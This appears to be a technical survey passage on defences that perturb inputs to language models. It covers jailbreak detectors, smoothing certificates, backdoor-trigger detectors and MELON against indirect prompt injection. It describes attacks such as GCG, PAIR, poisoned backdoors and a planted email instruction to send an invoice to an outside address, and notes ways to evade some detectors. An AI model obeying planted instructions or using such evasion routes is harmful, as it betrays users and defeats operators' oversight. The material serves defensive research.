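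| Text | Mainly the most repetitive sentences | Targeted replacement; targeted insertion |
| Image | Geometry | Horizontal flip; vertical flip; rotation; crop and resize |
| Image | One region | A small black patch |
| Image | Colour and detail | Inverted bright pixels; greyscale; blur; shifted colours; fewer colour levels |

Jailbreak writers often repeat the rules of an invented role or scenario, and the targeted edits exploit this habit. JailGuard finds the three sentences with the most high-frequency words and edits their characters at five times the normal rate. By default, it mixes three kinds of edit for text (added punctuation, targeted insertion and translation) and three for images (rotation, blur and fewer colour levels).

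Detection has five steps:

1. **Answers.** Make eight altered copies and collect the model's answer to each.
2. **Similarity.** Turn each answer into an embedding and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. **Profile.** Divide each answer's eight similarities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities.
4. **Divergence.** Compare every pair of profiles P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is 0 for identical profiles.
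5. **Threshold.** Raise an alarm if any divergence reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images.

Suppose seven copies produce the same answer and the eighth produces a refusal whose similarity to the others is 0.6. The largest divergence is 0.065 with natural logarithms, so this one refusal is enough for JailGuard to flag the prompt. If the eighth answer had a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence would be only 0.0025. Eight similar refusals would also show little divergence, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags a prompt if every answer contains a refusal phrase.

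The text test used GPT-3.5, with 6,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 attacks that had already worked on it. The attacks were split evenly between jailbreaks and prompt injections. The image test used MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, with 600 ordinary inputs and 400 attacks.

| Input and detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, JailGuard | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% |
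| Text, SmoothLLM (best version) | 45.0% | 6.1% | 74.3% |
| Text, language model as judge | 87.8% | 37.6% | 72.6% |
| Images, JailGuard | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% |
| Images, MiniGPT-4 as judge | 34.0% | 4.8% | 70.7% |

These results probably make JailGuard look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of alterations on 70% of the data, then reported results on the full dataset. The comparison also puts SmoothLLM at a disadvantage on prompt injections, because it looks for refusals and a failed injection usually produces a normal answer.

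Some of the false alarms come from ordinary requests with many good answers. A request to suggest names for a chat group produces different names on every run, even when the wording is unchanged. JailGuard does not control for this variation. Sampling several answers to the unaltered prompt, as Rauba and colleagues do in their test, would show how much variation to expect by chance.

More copies don't solve the problem, because a single unusual pair is enough to trigger an alarm. As the number of copies rose from 2 to 32, the share of text attacks detected rose from 66% to 100%, but accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. With enough copies of an ordinary question about whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, a few correct but oddly worded answers raised the divergence to 0.11.

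Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who pads the prompt with harmless repetitive text to draw the targeted edits away from the attack. The padding lowered detection by at most six percentage points. They did not test an attacker who optimises a prompt to get the same harmful answer from every edited copy, which would be a more direct way to evade the detector.

### Neutralising attacks with a vote

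*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing from images to prompts. The idea came from a weakness in GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of apparent gibberish to add to a harmful request. Without a defence, GCG worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, two early open models. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the added string could reduce its success rate to below 1%.

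SmoothLLM works without locating the string, because its changes can fall anywhere in the prompt. It makes several copies of the prompt and separately changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be as simple as a search for refusal phrases, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and a harmless one otherwise.

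A majority vote helps only if a single altered copy of the prompt stops the attack more than half the time. Suppose each of five copies does so with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The vote blocks the attack if at least three copies stop it, which happens with probability 0.84. If each copy stops the attack with probability only 0.4, the vote blocks it with probability 0.32, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

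| Chance that one copy defuses the attack | Vote of 2 copies | Vote of 5 copies | Vote of 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Two copies work surprisingly well because SmoothLLM treats a tied vote as harmless, so it blocks the attack if either copy fails to jailbreak the model. Two copies with 10% of their characters swapped reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1% on both models.

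The gains were smaller against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent language until one version works. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of GCG, optimised against a mathematical stand-in for the defence, and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. As with adversarial images, this result shows only that one adaptive attack failed.

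A perplexity filter, a much simpler defence, also reduced GCG's success to near zero, without any altered copies. It rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as gibberish. SmoothLLM's extra runs are therefore easier to justify against attacks that read as normal text. The extra runs also depend on a judge, and an operator with a reliable judge could instead check the answer to the original prompt and block it if it is harmful.

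### What the certificate assumes

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it blocks an attack. The formula assumes that the added string is k-unstable, which means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the string's characters have changed and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a random copy has at least k changes in the string. With N copies, the probability of blocking the attack is

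Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes are enough to break the attack, it will fail in nearly every copy. But if the attack still works after 20 changes, α is 0 and the formula gives no guarantee.

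Real attacks don't have such a sharp breaking point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG still worked on Llama 2 as the number of changed characters rose, and found a gradual decline:

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

Their November 2025 revision of the certificate therefore allows some altered attacks to succeed. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k changes, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives a lower limit for α:

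α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the changes fall in the string)

If an operator accepts an ε of 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character string, at least six of 24 random changes fall in the string 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95% chance of blocking the attack, but by their formula three copies give 98.6%.

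The definition applies to each string, but the curve is an average over many. Suppose 95% of strings always fail after six changes and 5% never do. The average is still 0.05, but the same 5% will get past the vote however many copies it uses. The constant 0.013 in the fitted curve could reflect a small group of such attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two models with 7 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

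### Rewriting, repairing and hiding words

Later methods replace random typing errors with changes that a language model handles better. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations, and takes a vote among the answers. A small network learns which kind of rewrite suits each prompt.

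*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, DR-Smoothing, damages random characters or words in copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or otherwise rewriting it. The damage is meant to break the attack, and the repair is meant to give the model normal text again. If most copies get an answer instead of a refusal, the system answers the original prompt.

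The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, the newest of the four models. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several persuasion and framing strategies. The last column shows how often the model followed ordinary instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
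| Perplexity filter | 0% | 32% | 60% | 61.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| DR-Smoothing | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt its prompts to DR-Smoothing, the attack's success rate rose only from 10% to 12% on Qwen2.5 and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5. They did not adapt AutoDAN-Turbo, the stronger attack. The network that chooses the repairs was also trained on jailbreak prompts, which may help it most against attacks similar to those prompts.

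They also prove a general condition for smoothing. To block an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that one copy defuses it with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For ten copies and an ε of 0.05, this gives 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact vote formula requires only about 0.70. Because α has to come from experiments, the condition alone doesn't show that any particular attack meets it.

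*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that hides a random share of the user's tokens from the model in each copy of the prompt. The model is fine-tuned to recognise harmful requests from the tokens that remain. On Llama 3 8B with 70% of the tokens visible, the method reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 84.2% to 1.2% and the rates of two other attacks from about 70% to below 2%.

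The guarantee that accompanies these results is wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that, at this setting, an attacker can't change the verdict on a typical prompt by editing up to eight tokens. But a single edited token is visible in 70% of the copies, so in the worst case it can decide the vote. Their theorem requires the leading verdict's share of the vote to exceed the other's by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the chance that a copy hides every edited token. The last line of their proof, however, requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). For one edited token, ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on this proof.

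### The August 2026 audit

Many jailbreaks are fluent prompts that place the harmful request in a story, role or hypothetical case where it seems to belong. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences against such prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as forums and chat servers, and the full study produced 13,800 records. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and people checked a sample.

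Four of the defences alter the prompt. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of the characters swapped, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. Self-denoised smoothing hid 30% of the words, asked the model to fill the gaps and took a vote over seven copies. Erase-and-check deletes words from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If an attack consists of a plainly harmful request followed by a short string, one of the deletions leaves only the request, which the filter can recognise.

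The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
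| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.2% |

No defence gave consistent protection. However, four of the models refused every prompt even with no defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite could benefit from one. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of defence.

### Why fluent attacks survive edits

A jailbreak prompt that tells a story about a fictional chemist keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. The prompt doesn't depend on a short string, so disabling it takes more changes than SmoothLLM makes, and erase-and-check had no such string to isolate. Deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt produced the same average success rate, 13.16%, because the remaining text still contained the story and the request.

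A more basic problem with semantic smoothing is that a rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves any harmful intent. Self-denoised smoothing has the model fill in masked words, but the 70% of a role-play prompt left visible largely determines those words, so the model can rebuild the attack.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that character noise raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38% because the model had learned to refuse harmful requests in clean text. Noise makes a request look less familiar but leaves it understandable, which may be enough to turn a borderline refusal into an answer. They predict that more noise would increase the effect, but did not test this.

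The vote itself could contribute. If a prompt succeeds in 60% of single runs, a majority of five copies will succeed 68% of the time, even if the noise has no effect. Judging errors could also contribute, since Robey and colleagues found that some judges count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a successful jailbreak.

The rise may also be partly chance, since its p-value was about 0.03 without correction for the study's 30 comparisons. The erase-and-check results are another reason for caution. As Pratap and colleagues describe it, this defence only blocks prompts and never changes what the model reads, so it can't make an attack succeed. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% under it, so something else must have differed between the runs.

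Self-denoised smoothing halved Granite's rate (p < 0.001), which is the clearest effect in the table and a beneficial one, although Phi-4's rate rose. Pratap and colleagues describe such changes as noise, which understates the Granite result.

Fluent attacks don't always survive perturbation, as Lin and colleagues' results for PAIR show. PAIR stops once it finds a wording that works on one model, and that wording may be fragile. Prompts that people share online have already worked for many users with different requests, so they may be sturdier. The audit did not adapt its prompts to any defence, and an attacker who did should succeed at least as often. The audit also did not test JailGuard, which can detect an attack when only one of eight copies behaves differently, so the results don't show how well checking for diverging answers would detect these prompts.

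### Harm to ordinary use

Smoothing can make a model worse at normal tasks, because SmoothLLM returns an answer to a damaged prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%, even with 20 copies of each prompt.

Perturbing a prompt does more damage when its instructions are detailed. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced the share of instructions that Qwen2.5 followed from 61.6% to 31.3%, and erase-and-check reduced it to 34.4%. In one example, random changes to a request for a letter "in all lowercase letters" led the model to use capitals. It followed the instruction after the repair step.

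Hiding tokens has a similar drawback. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 34.2% when 10% of the tokens were left visible and 67.9% at their preferred setting of 70%. Pratap and colleagues did not measure how often the defences led models to refuse harmless requests.

Every method also adds computation. DR-Smoothing took 1.6 seconds per prompt with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run. JailGuard's eight copies used up to 4,000 tokens per prompt, which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5's prices.

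### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks make up a small share of the prompts most systems receive, so most alarms can be false even when a detector seems accurate. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector flags 90% of jailbreaks and 5% of other prompts, then under 2% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks.

JailGuard's measured rates for text give a worse result. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, it would flag 86 jailbreaks and about 13,800 ordinary prompts, so about one flagged prompt in 160 would be a jailbreak. An operator who blocked every flagged prompt would reject nearly one ordinary request in seven.

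For this reason, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, judge detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks from the prompt, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from 2023. When retrained weekly on its own labels, the model caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks at that rate. In the example above, about half of its alarms would be for actual jailbreaks.

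A trained detector can become outdated. Piet and colleagues found that, without retraining, the share of jailbreaks one detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They tested it on jailbreaks that people had written for general use, and assumed that the attackers did not know about the detector.

JailGuard might still be useful as a second check. If it ran only on the roughly 200 prompts that the trained detector flagged, and the two detectors made unrelated errors, about 86 jailbreaks and 14 ordinary prompts would remain flagged. The share of alarms that were real would rise from 50% to 86%, but 14 more jailbreaks would be missed. Only about 200 prompts would need the eight extra runs, instead of 100,000. However, the errors may be related, since a long role-play written for fun could be flagged by the trained detector and also produce different answers on every run.

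## Backdoor triggers and injected instructions

The detectors described so far raise an alarm when a change to the input alters the model's answer. Some attacks call for the opposite rule, which raises an alarm when the model's behaviour stays the same after a change that should have altered it. A backdoored model can give the attacker's chosen answer to any input that contains the trigger. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email may take the same action whatever its user asked for.

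This reversed alarm needs much stronger perturbations, drastic enough that a normal answer would almost certainly change. Rotating a photograph by 2 degrees is no use, because an ordinary label should stay the same too.

### STRIP and blended images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) flags an input to an image classifier if the predicted label changes unusually little when the input is perturbed. For one test case, the researchers stamped a small square on the corner of 600 training images of handwritten digits and labelled all 600 as 7. The resulting network labelled 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. It still classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, about as many as a clean network, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

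STRIP checks each new image in four steps:

1. **Blend.** Draw 100 clean images at random and superimpose each one on a copy of the new image.
2. **Classify.** Run the network on all 100 blends.
3. **Score.** Calculate the entropy of the class probabilities for each blend and average the 100 results.
4. **Apply a threshold.** Flag the image if the average is unusually low.

When Gao and colleagues blended an ordinary 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit varied. When they added the square trigger to the 8 and repeated the blending, the network predicted 7 every time.

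STRIP's score is the average entropy of the network's predictions on the individual blends, which ignores disagreement between blends. STRIP would therefore also flag an image if the network were certain of a different digit in every blend. The method works because blending usually leaves the network unsure about a clean image. The network was less unsure about clean digits, which had an average entropy of 0.196 bits, than about clean CIFAR-10 photographs, which averaged about 1 bit.

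The operator can set the threshold using only the scores of clean images, without any examples of the trigger. Gao and colleagues tested each trigger on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images.

| Images | Trigger | Triggered images missed at 2% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 1.1% | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits | Heart as large as the image | 0% | 0% |
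| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small patch | 0% | 0% |

They write that a 1% false alarm rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, but they report a miss rate of 1.85% for the small square. The other results are very strong. For the small patch on CIFAR-10, the highest score for a triggered image was less than a millionth of the lowest score for a clean one. On traffic signs, ten blends worked as well as 100 and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

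STRIP assumes that one trigger works on any input and still works after the blending. Triggers that break this assumption can go undetected.

### Extending STRIP to text and audio

Two sentences can't be superimposed like two photographs, so Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, replaced 70% of the words in each copy of a text with important words from other texts. They tested this extended method, STRIP-ViTA, on small classifiers of film reviews and consumer complaints, using triggers of seven or ten words scattered through the text. When a 100-word review contains seven trigger words, more than 90% of the copies keep at least one.

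Film reviews were harder at first because they have only two classes, positive and negative. A randomly chosen review often belongs to the same class as the one under test, so its words may not change the label. Drawing the replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class cut the share of missed triggers from 10.3% to 2.05%, at a 3% false alarm rate.

For audio, the task was to recognise spoken digits, and the trigger was a burst of background noise. The perturbation added another recording to the clip.

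| Task and network | Missed at 3% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Complaints, recurrent network | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| Spoken digits, 1D convolutional network | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits, 2D convolutional network | 5.45% | 7.75% |

The audio figures exclude clips where the trigger failed to change the label. The abstract gives average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, but the figures in the table average 1.9% and 4.5%. STRIP-ViTA was clearly less reliable on text and audio than on images, especially when the operator could tolerate few false alarms.

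### Why open-ended answers are different

STRIP relies on a triggered input producing one fixed label, but a backdoor in a language model may have no fixed output. In one common design, the trigger switches off the model's refusals, so the model follows whatever harmful request accompanies the trigger. Its answers then vary with the request, as normal answers do.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a STRIP-style check could detect this by adding an unrelated question about flying a kite to each prompt and measuring how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. The results for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped heavily, so the check did not separate them.

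BEAT uses the user's prompt as the perturbation, rather than perturbing the prompt itself. It adds the prompt to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. An ordinary prompt has little effect on the refusal, but a prompt that contains the trigger makes the model much more likely to comply with the probe.

BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the combined text, keeping only the first ten words of each because refusals come early. It then calculates the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer are 1 apart. If the model refuses the probe all ten times and the combined text nine times, the earth mover's distance is 0.1. If it refuses the combined text only once, the distance is 0.9 and BEAT raises an alarm.

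BEAT averaged an AUROC above 0.99 on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false alarm rate. A detector that translated the prompt into another language and back, and flagged large changes in the answer, caught fewer than half on average. BEAT can be this accurate because it tests for one specific effect, the loss of refusals. It would probably miss a backdoor that inserts an advertisement but leaves refusals intact.

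### Hiding a few words at a time

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) looks for a sudden change instead of unusual stability. For a 100-word prompt, it makes 200 copies, two for each word, and masks about four words in each copy. If the prompt contains a short trigger, only a few copies will hide it. The detector measures how much each copy changes the raw scores for the original answer. The suspicion score is how many standard deviations the largest change is above the average.

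STRIP and UniGuardian look for opposite signs of a trigger because STRIP changes nearly all of the input and relies on the trigger surviving, while UniGuardian changes very little at a time and relies on some copies losing the trigger.

On Llama 8B models with a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal, UniGuardian's AUROC ranged from 0.94 to above 0.99. On prompt injections and jailbreaks, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 across four models. These tests included only successful attacks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an important word in a clean prompt can also change the answer. In "What is the capital of France?", hiding "France" affects the answer far more than hiding "the". The score worsens this problem because it measures how much one copy stands out from the others, even if all the changes are small.

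*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a suspect model's answers back to it as new prompts. This tests the model as a whole and does not identify which user's input contains a trigger.

### Backdoor detectors that need no altered copies

A backdoor can also leave signs in a single run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *ConfGuard* that defences built for classifiers suit language models poorly, because the range of possible outputs is huge and repeated runs are slow. They instead look for unnaturally high confidence within one answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and training lasts three rounds, the model is trained on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but on each ordinary example only three times. It therefore produces the sentence with almost complete confidence.

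ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It caught nearly all triggered answers with few false alarms in most tests. It might miss backdoors that don't produce a fixed sentence, and it might wrongly flag famous quotations.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoor triggers using the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model suggests the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the main model, a clean draft model keeps suggesting normal text, so the main model rejects more of its suggestions. For four kinds of backdoor, the acceptance rate fell by 45 to 51 percentage points, and the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97. When the detector caught 95% of triggered prompts, it also flagged 3% to 10% of clean ones.

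The method had an AUROC of 0.93 even when the planted behaviour was normal-looking code with a security flaw. Its AUROC was only 0.57 when the trigger made the model promote a brand in its own words, because the draft model could predict most of that text. The other detectors in that test scored between 0.51 and 0.66.

| Method | What it changes | Warning sign | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Most of the input | Steady, confident predictions | Class probabilities |
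| BEAT | Adds the user's prompt to a harmful request | The refusal disappears | Text only |
| UniGuardian | A few words at a time | One copy changes the scores far more than the rest | Raw scores |
| ConfGuard | Nothing | A long run of near-certain tokens | The top probability for each token |
| SpecGuard | Nothing | Unusually many rejected suggestions | A clean draft model |

SpecGuard requires almost no extra computation for a service that already uses speculative decoding. A perturbation method is easier to justify when the model returns only text, a setting in which BEAT works.

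### Running an agent again without its task

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to search an inbox or send a message. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, distinguish direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the user is the victim of an instruction hidden in retrieved material.

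Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, designed a defence against indirect attacks. They reason that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted instruction and hardly at all on the user's task. MELON therefore replaces the task and checks whether the action stays the same:

1. **Original run.** Let the agent choose its next tool call for the user's task, but don't carry out the call yet.
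2. **Masked run.** Give the agent everything its tools have returned so far, with a neutral task in place of the user's. The neutral task is to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
3. **Storage.** Record any tool calls from the masked run without carrying them out.
4. **Comparison.** Compare the original run's next call with every stored call, using embeddings. Stop the agent if any similarity is above 0.8.

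Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the time of Friday's meeting and add it to the calendar. One email in the inbox gives the time as 3 pm, and another contains a planted instruction to send the latest invoice to an outside address.

| Step | Next call in the original run | Call in the masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox | None, since there is nothing to read yet | The search goes ahead and returns both emails |
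| 2 | Add the 3 pm meeting to the calendar | Send the invoice to the outside address | MELON stores the masked call; the two differ, so the calendar entry goes ahead |
| 3 | Send the invoice to the outside address | None | The call matches the stored one, and MELON stops the agent |

The stored calls matter because the two runs can reach the planted instruction at different times. In the example, the original run finishes the user's task before turning to the planted instruction, so comparing only the calls at step 3 would find nothing in the masked run and would not stop the invoice.

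The masked run needs a neutral task because an agent with no task may treat the earlier tool results as a pattern to continue. It could then make arbitrary calls that hide the attack or happen to match the user's real task. Summarizing normally needs no tools, so a tool call in the masked run probably comes from an instruction in the retrieved text.

MELON doesn't raise an alarm just because the masked run makes a call. If the email assistant ignores the planted instruction, it doesn't try to send the invoice in the original run, so it can finish the user's task.

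Zhu and colleagues tested each part of the method on GPT-4o with the most effective of their four attacks. The attack succeeded in 0.95% of cases against the full method, 1.75% without the stored calls and 2.70% when the user's task was simply deleted. Comparing the agent's whole response, including its text, raised the success rate to 17.33%. Comparing only the tool calls therefore contributed most, because the agent may describe the same harmful action in quite different words.

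### What MELON achieved and what it cost

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that has simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents and 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. The table averages the results over four styles of attack. The combined version also repeats the user's task in the prompt to keep the agent focused on it.

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
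|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 16.1% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o, MELON | 0.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o, combined | 0.3% | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini, none | 15.8% | 46.5% | 57.7% |
| o3-mini, MELON | 1.0% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| o3-mini, combined | 0.6% | 37.3% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 28.5% | 54.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MELON | 1.3% | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, combined | 0.7% | 52.9% | 67.0% |

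MELON stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered the share of completed tasks by 7 to 12 percentage points. A detector that used GPT-4o to flag injections in the retrieved text let through 1.3% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent, but the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks. The detector stopped the agent whenever it flagged an injection, including those the agent would have ignored.

The masked run roughly doubles the cost of the model calls, but it adds proportionally less delay because it can run at the same time as the original.

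MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because the agent would be obeying unchecked text, but they are still false alarms for a user who wrote the list.

Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect attacks of this kind.

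### The conditions of the guarantee

The paper's title calls MELON "provable". The proof covers an extended version that uses n different neutral tasks and raises an alarm if the average similarity between the original call and the masked calls is above a threshold θ. Let μ_B be the expected similarity for a normal run and μ_V the expected similarity for a hijacked one. Then

- chance of a false alarm ≤ e^(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)
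- chance of a missed attack ≤ e^(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

The bounds require μ_B < θ < μ_V. With μ_B = 0.3, θ = 0.5, μ_V = 0.7 and 100 neutral tasks, both bounds are e⁻⁸, or about 3.4 in 10,000, though Zhu and colleagues report 1.8 in 10,000. With a single neutral task, as in their main experiments, the same formula gives a bound of 92%, which is too high to be useful.

As with the revised SmoothLLM certificate, the condition must hold for each case, not just on average. Tasks that tell the agent to follow an outside to-do list could violate this condition, and would then cause false alarms however many neutral tasks MELON tries. Attacks that work through written replies fail the condition for hijacked runs, since they may involve no matching tool calls.

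### Later tests by other researchers

MELON has done much worse in later evaluations. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it on newly written injection cases, where attacks succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% with no defence. These percentages fit a test of 40 cases, so the difference may be a single attack. MELON still gave no measurable protection, while the PromptArmor defence reduced attack success to 7.5% with 90% of tasks completed. On cases from the original benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the test used a newer model. The low attack rates in older tests may therefore be weak evidence of how much a defence adds today.

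*MINE* (2026) tested MELON on questions about documents with planted instructions, using the benchmark from Chen and colleagues. Few attacks succeeded, but only 9.8% of the answers were right, and only 0.9% with longer documents, because MELON blocked the attacks by discarding the text that contained the answers. Zhu and colleagues designed MELON for agents that act through tools, so this setting is unfavourable to it, but common. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to MELON can get past it in most attempts.

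### Why one threshold cannot cover these attacks and hallucinations

A hallucination detector raises an alarm when disagreement is high, whereas STRIP and MELON raise one when the output changes too little. Giving a hallucination detector a second alarm for very low disagreement would not be enough to catch both kinds of fault, because they need different perturbations. The table gives invented disagreement scores for three answers.

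| Answer | After a mild rewording | After replacing most of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hallucinated | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fixed by a trigger | 0 | 0.1 |

After a mild rewording, an alarm that fires when the score is above 0.4 catches the hallucination, but no threshold can separate the triggered answer from the right one because neither changes. After a drastic change, an alarm that fires when the score is below 0.5 catches the triggered answer, but the right answer and the hallucination look alike because the question itself has changed.

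An operator who wants to detect both faults therefore needs two sets of altered inputs and two thresholds. The operator should set the first threshold using correct answers to reworded questions, and the second using ordinary inputs that have been drastically changed. For an agent, the second set would consist of runs with the user's task masked, in which a normal action should disappear.
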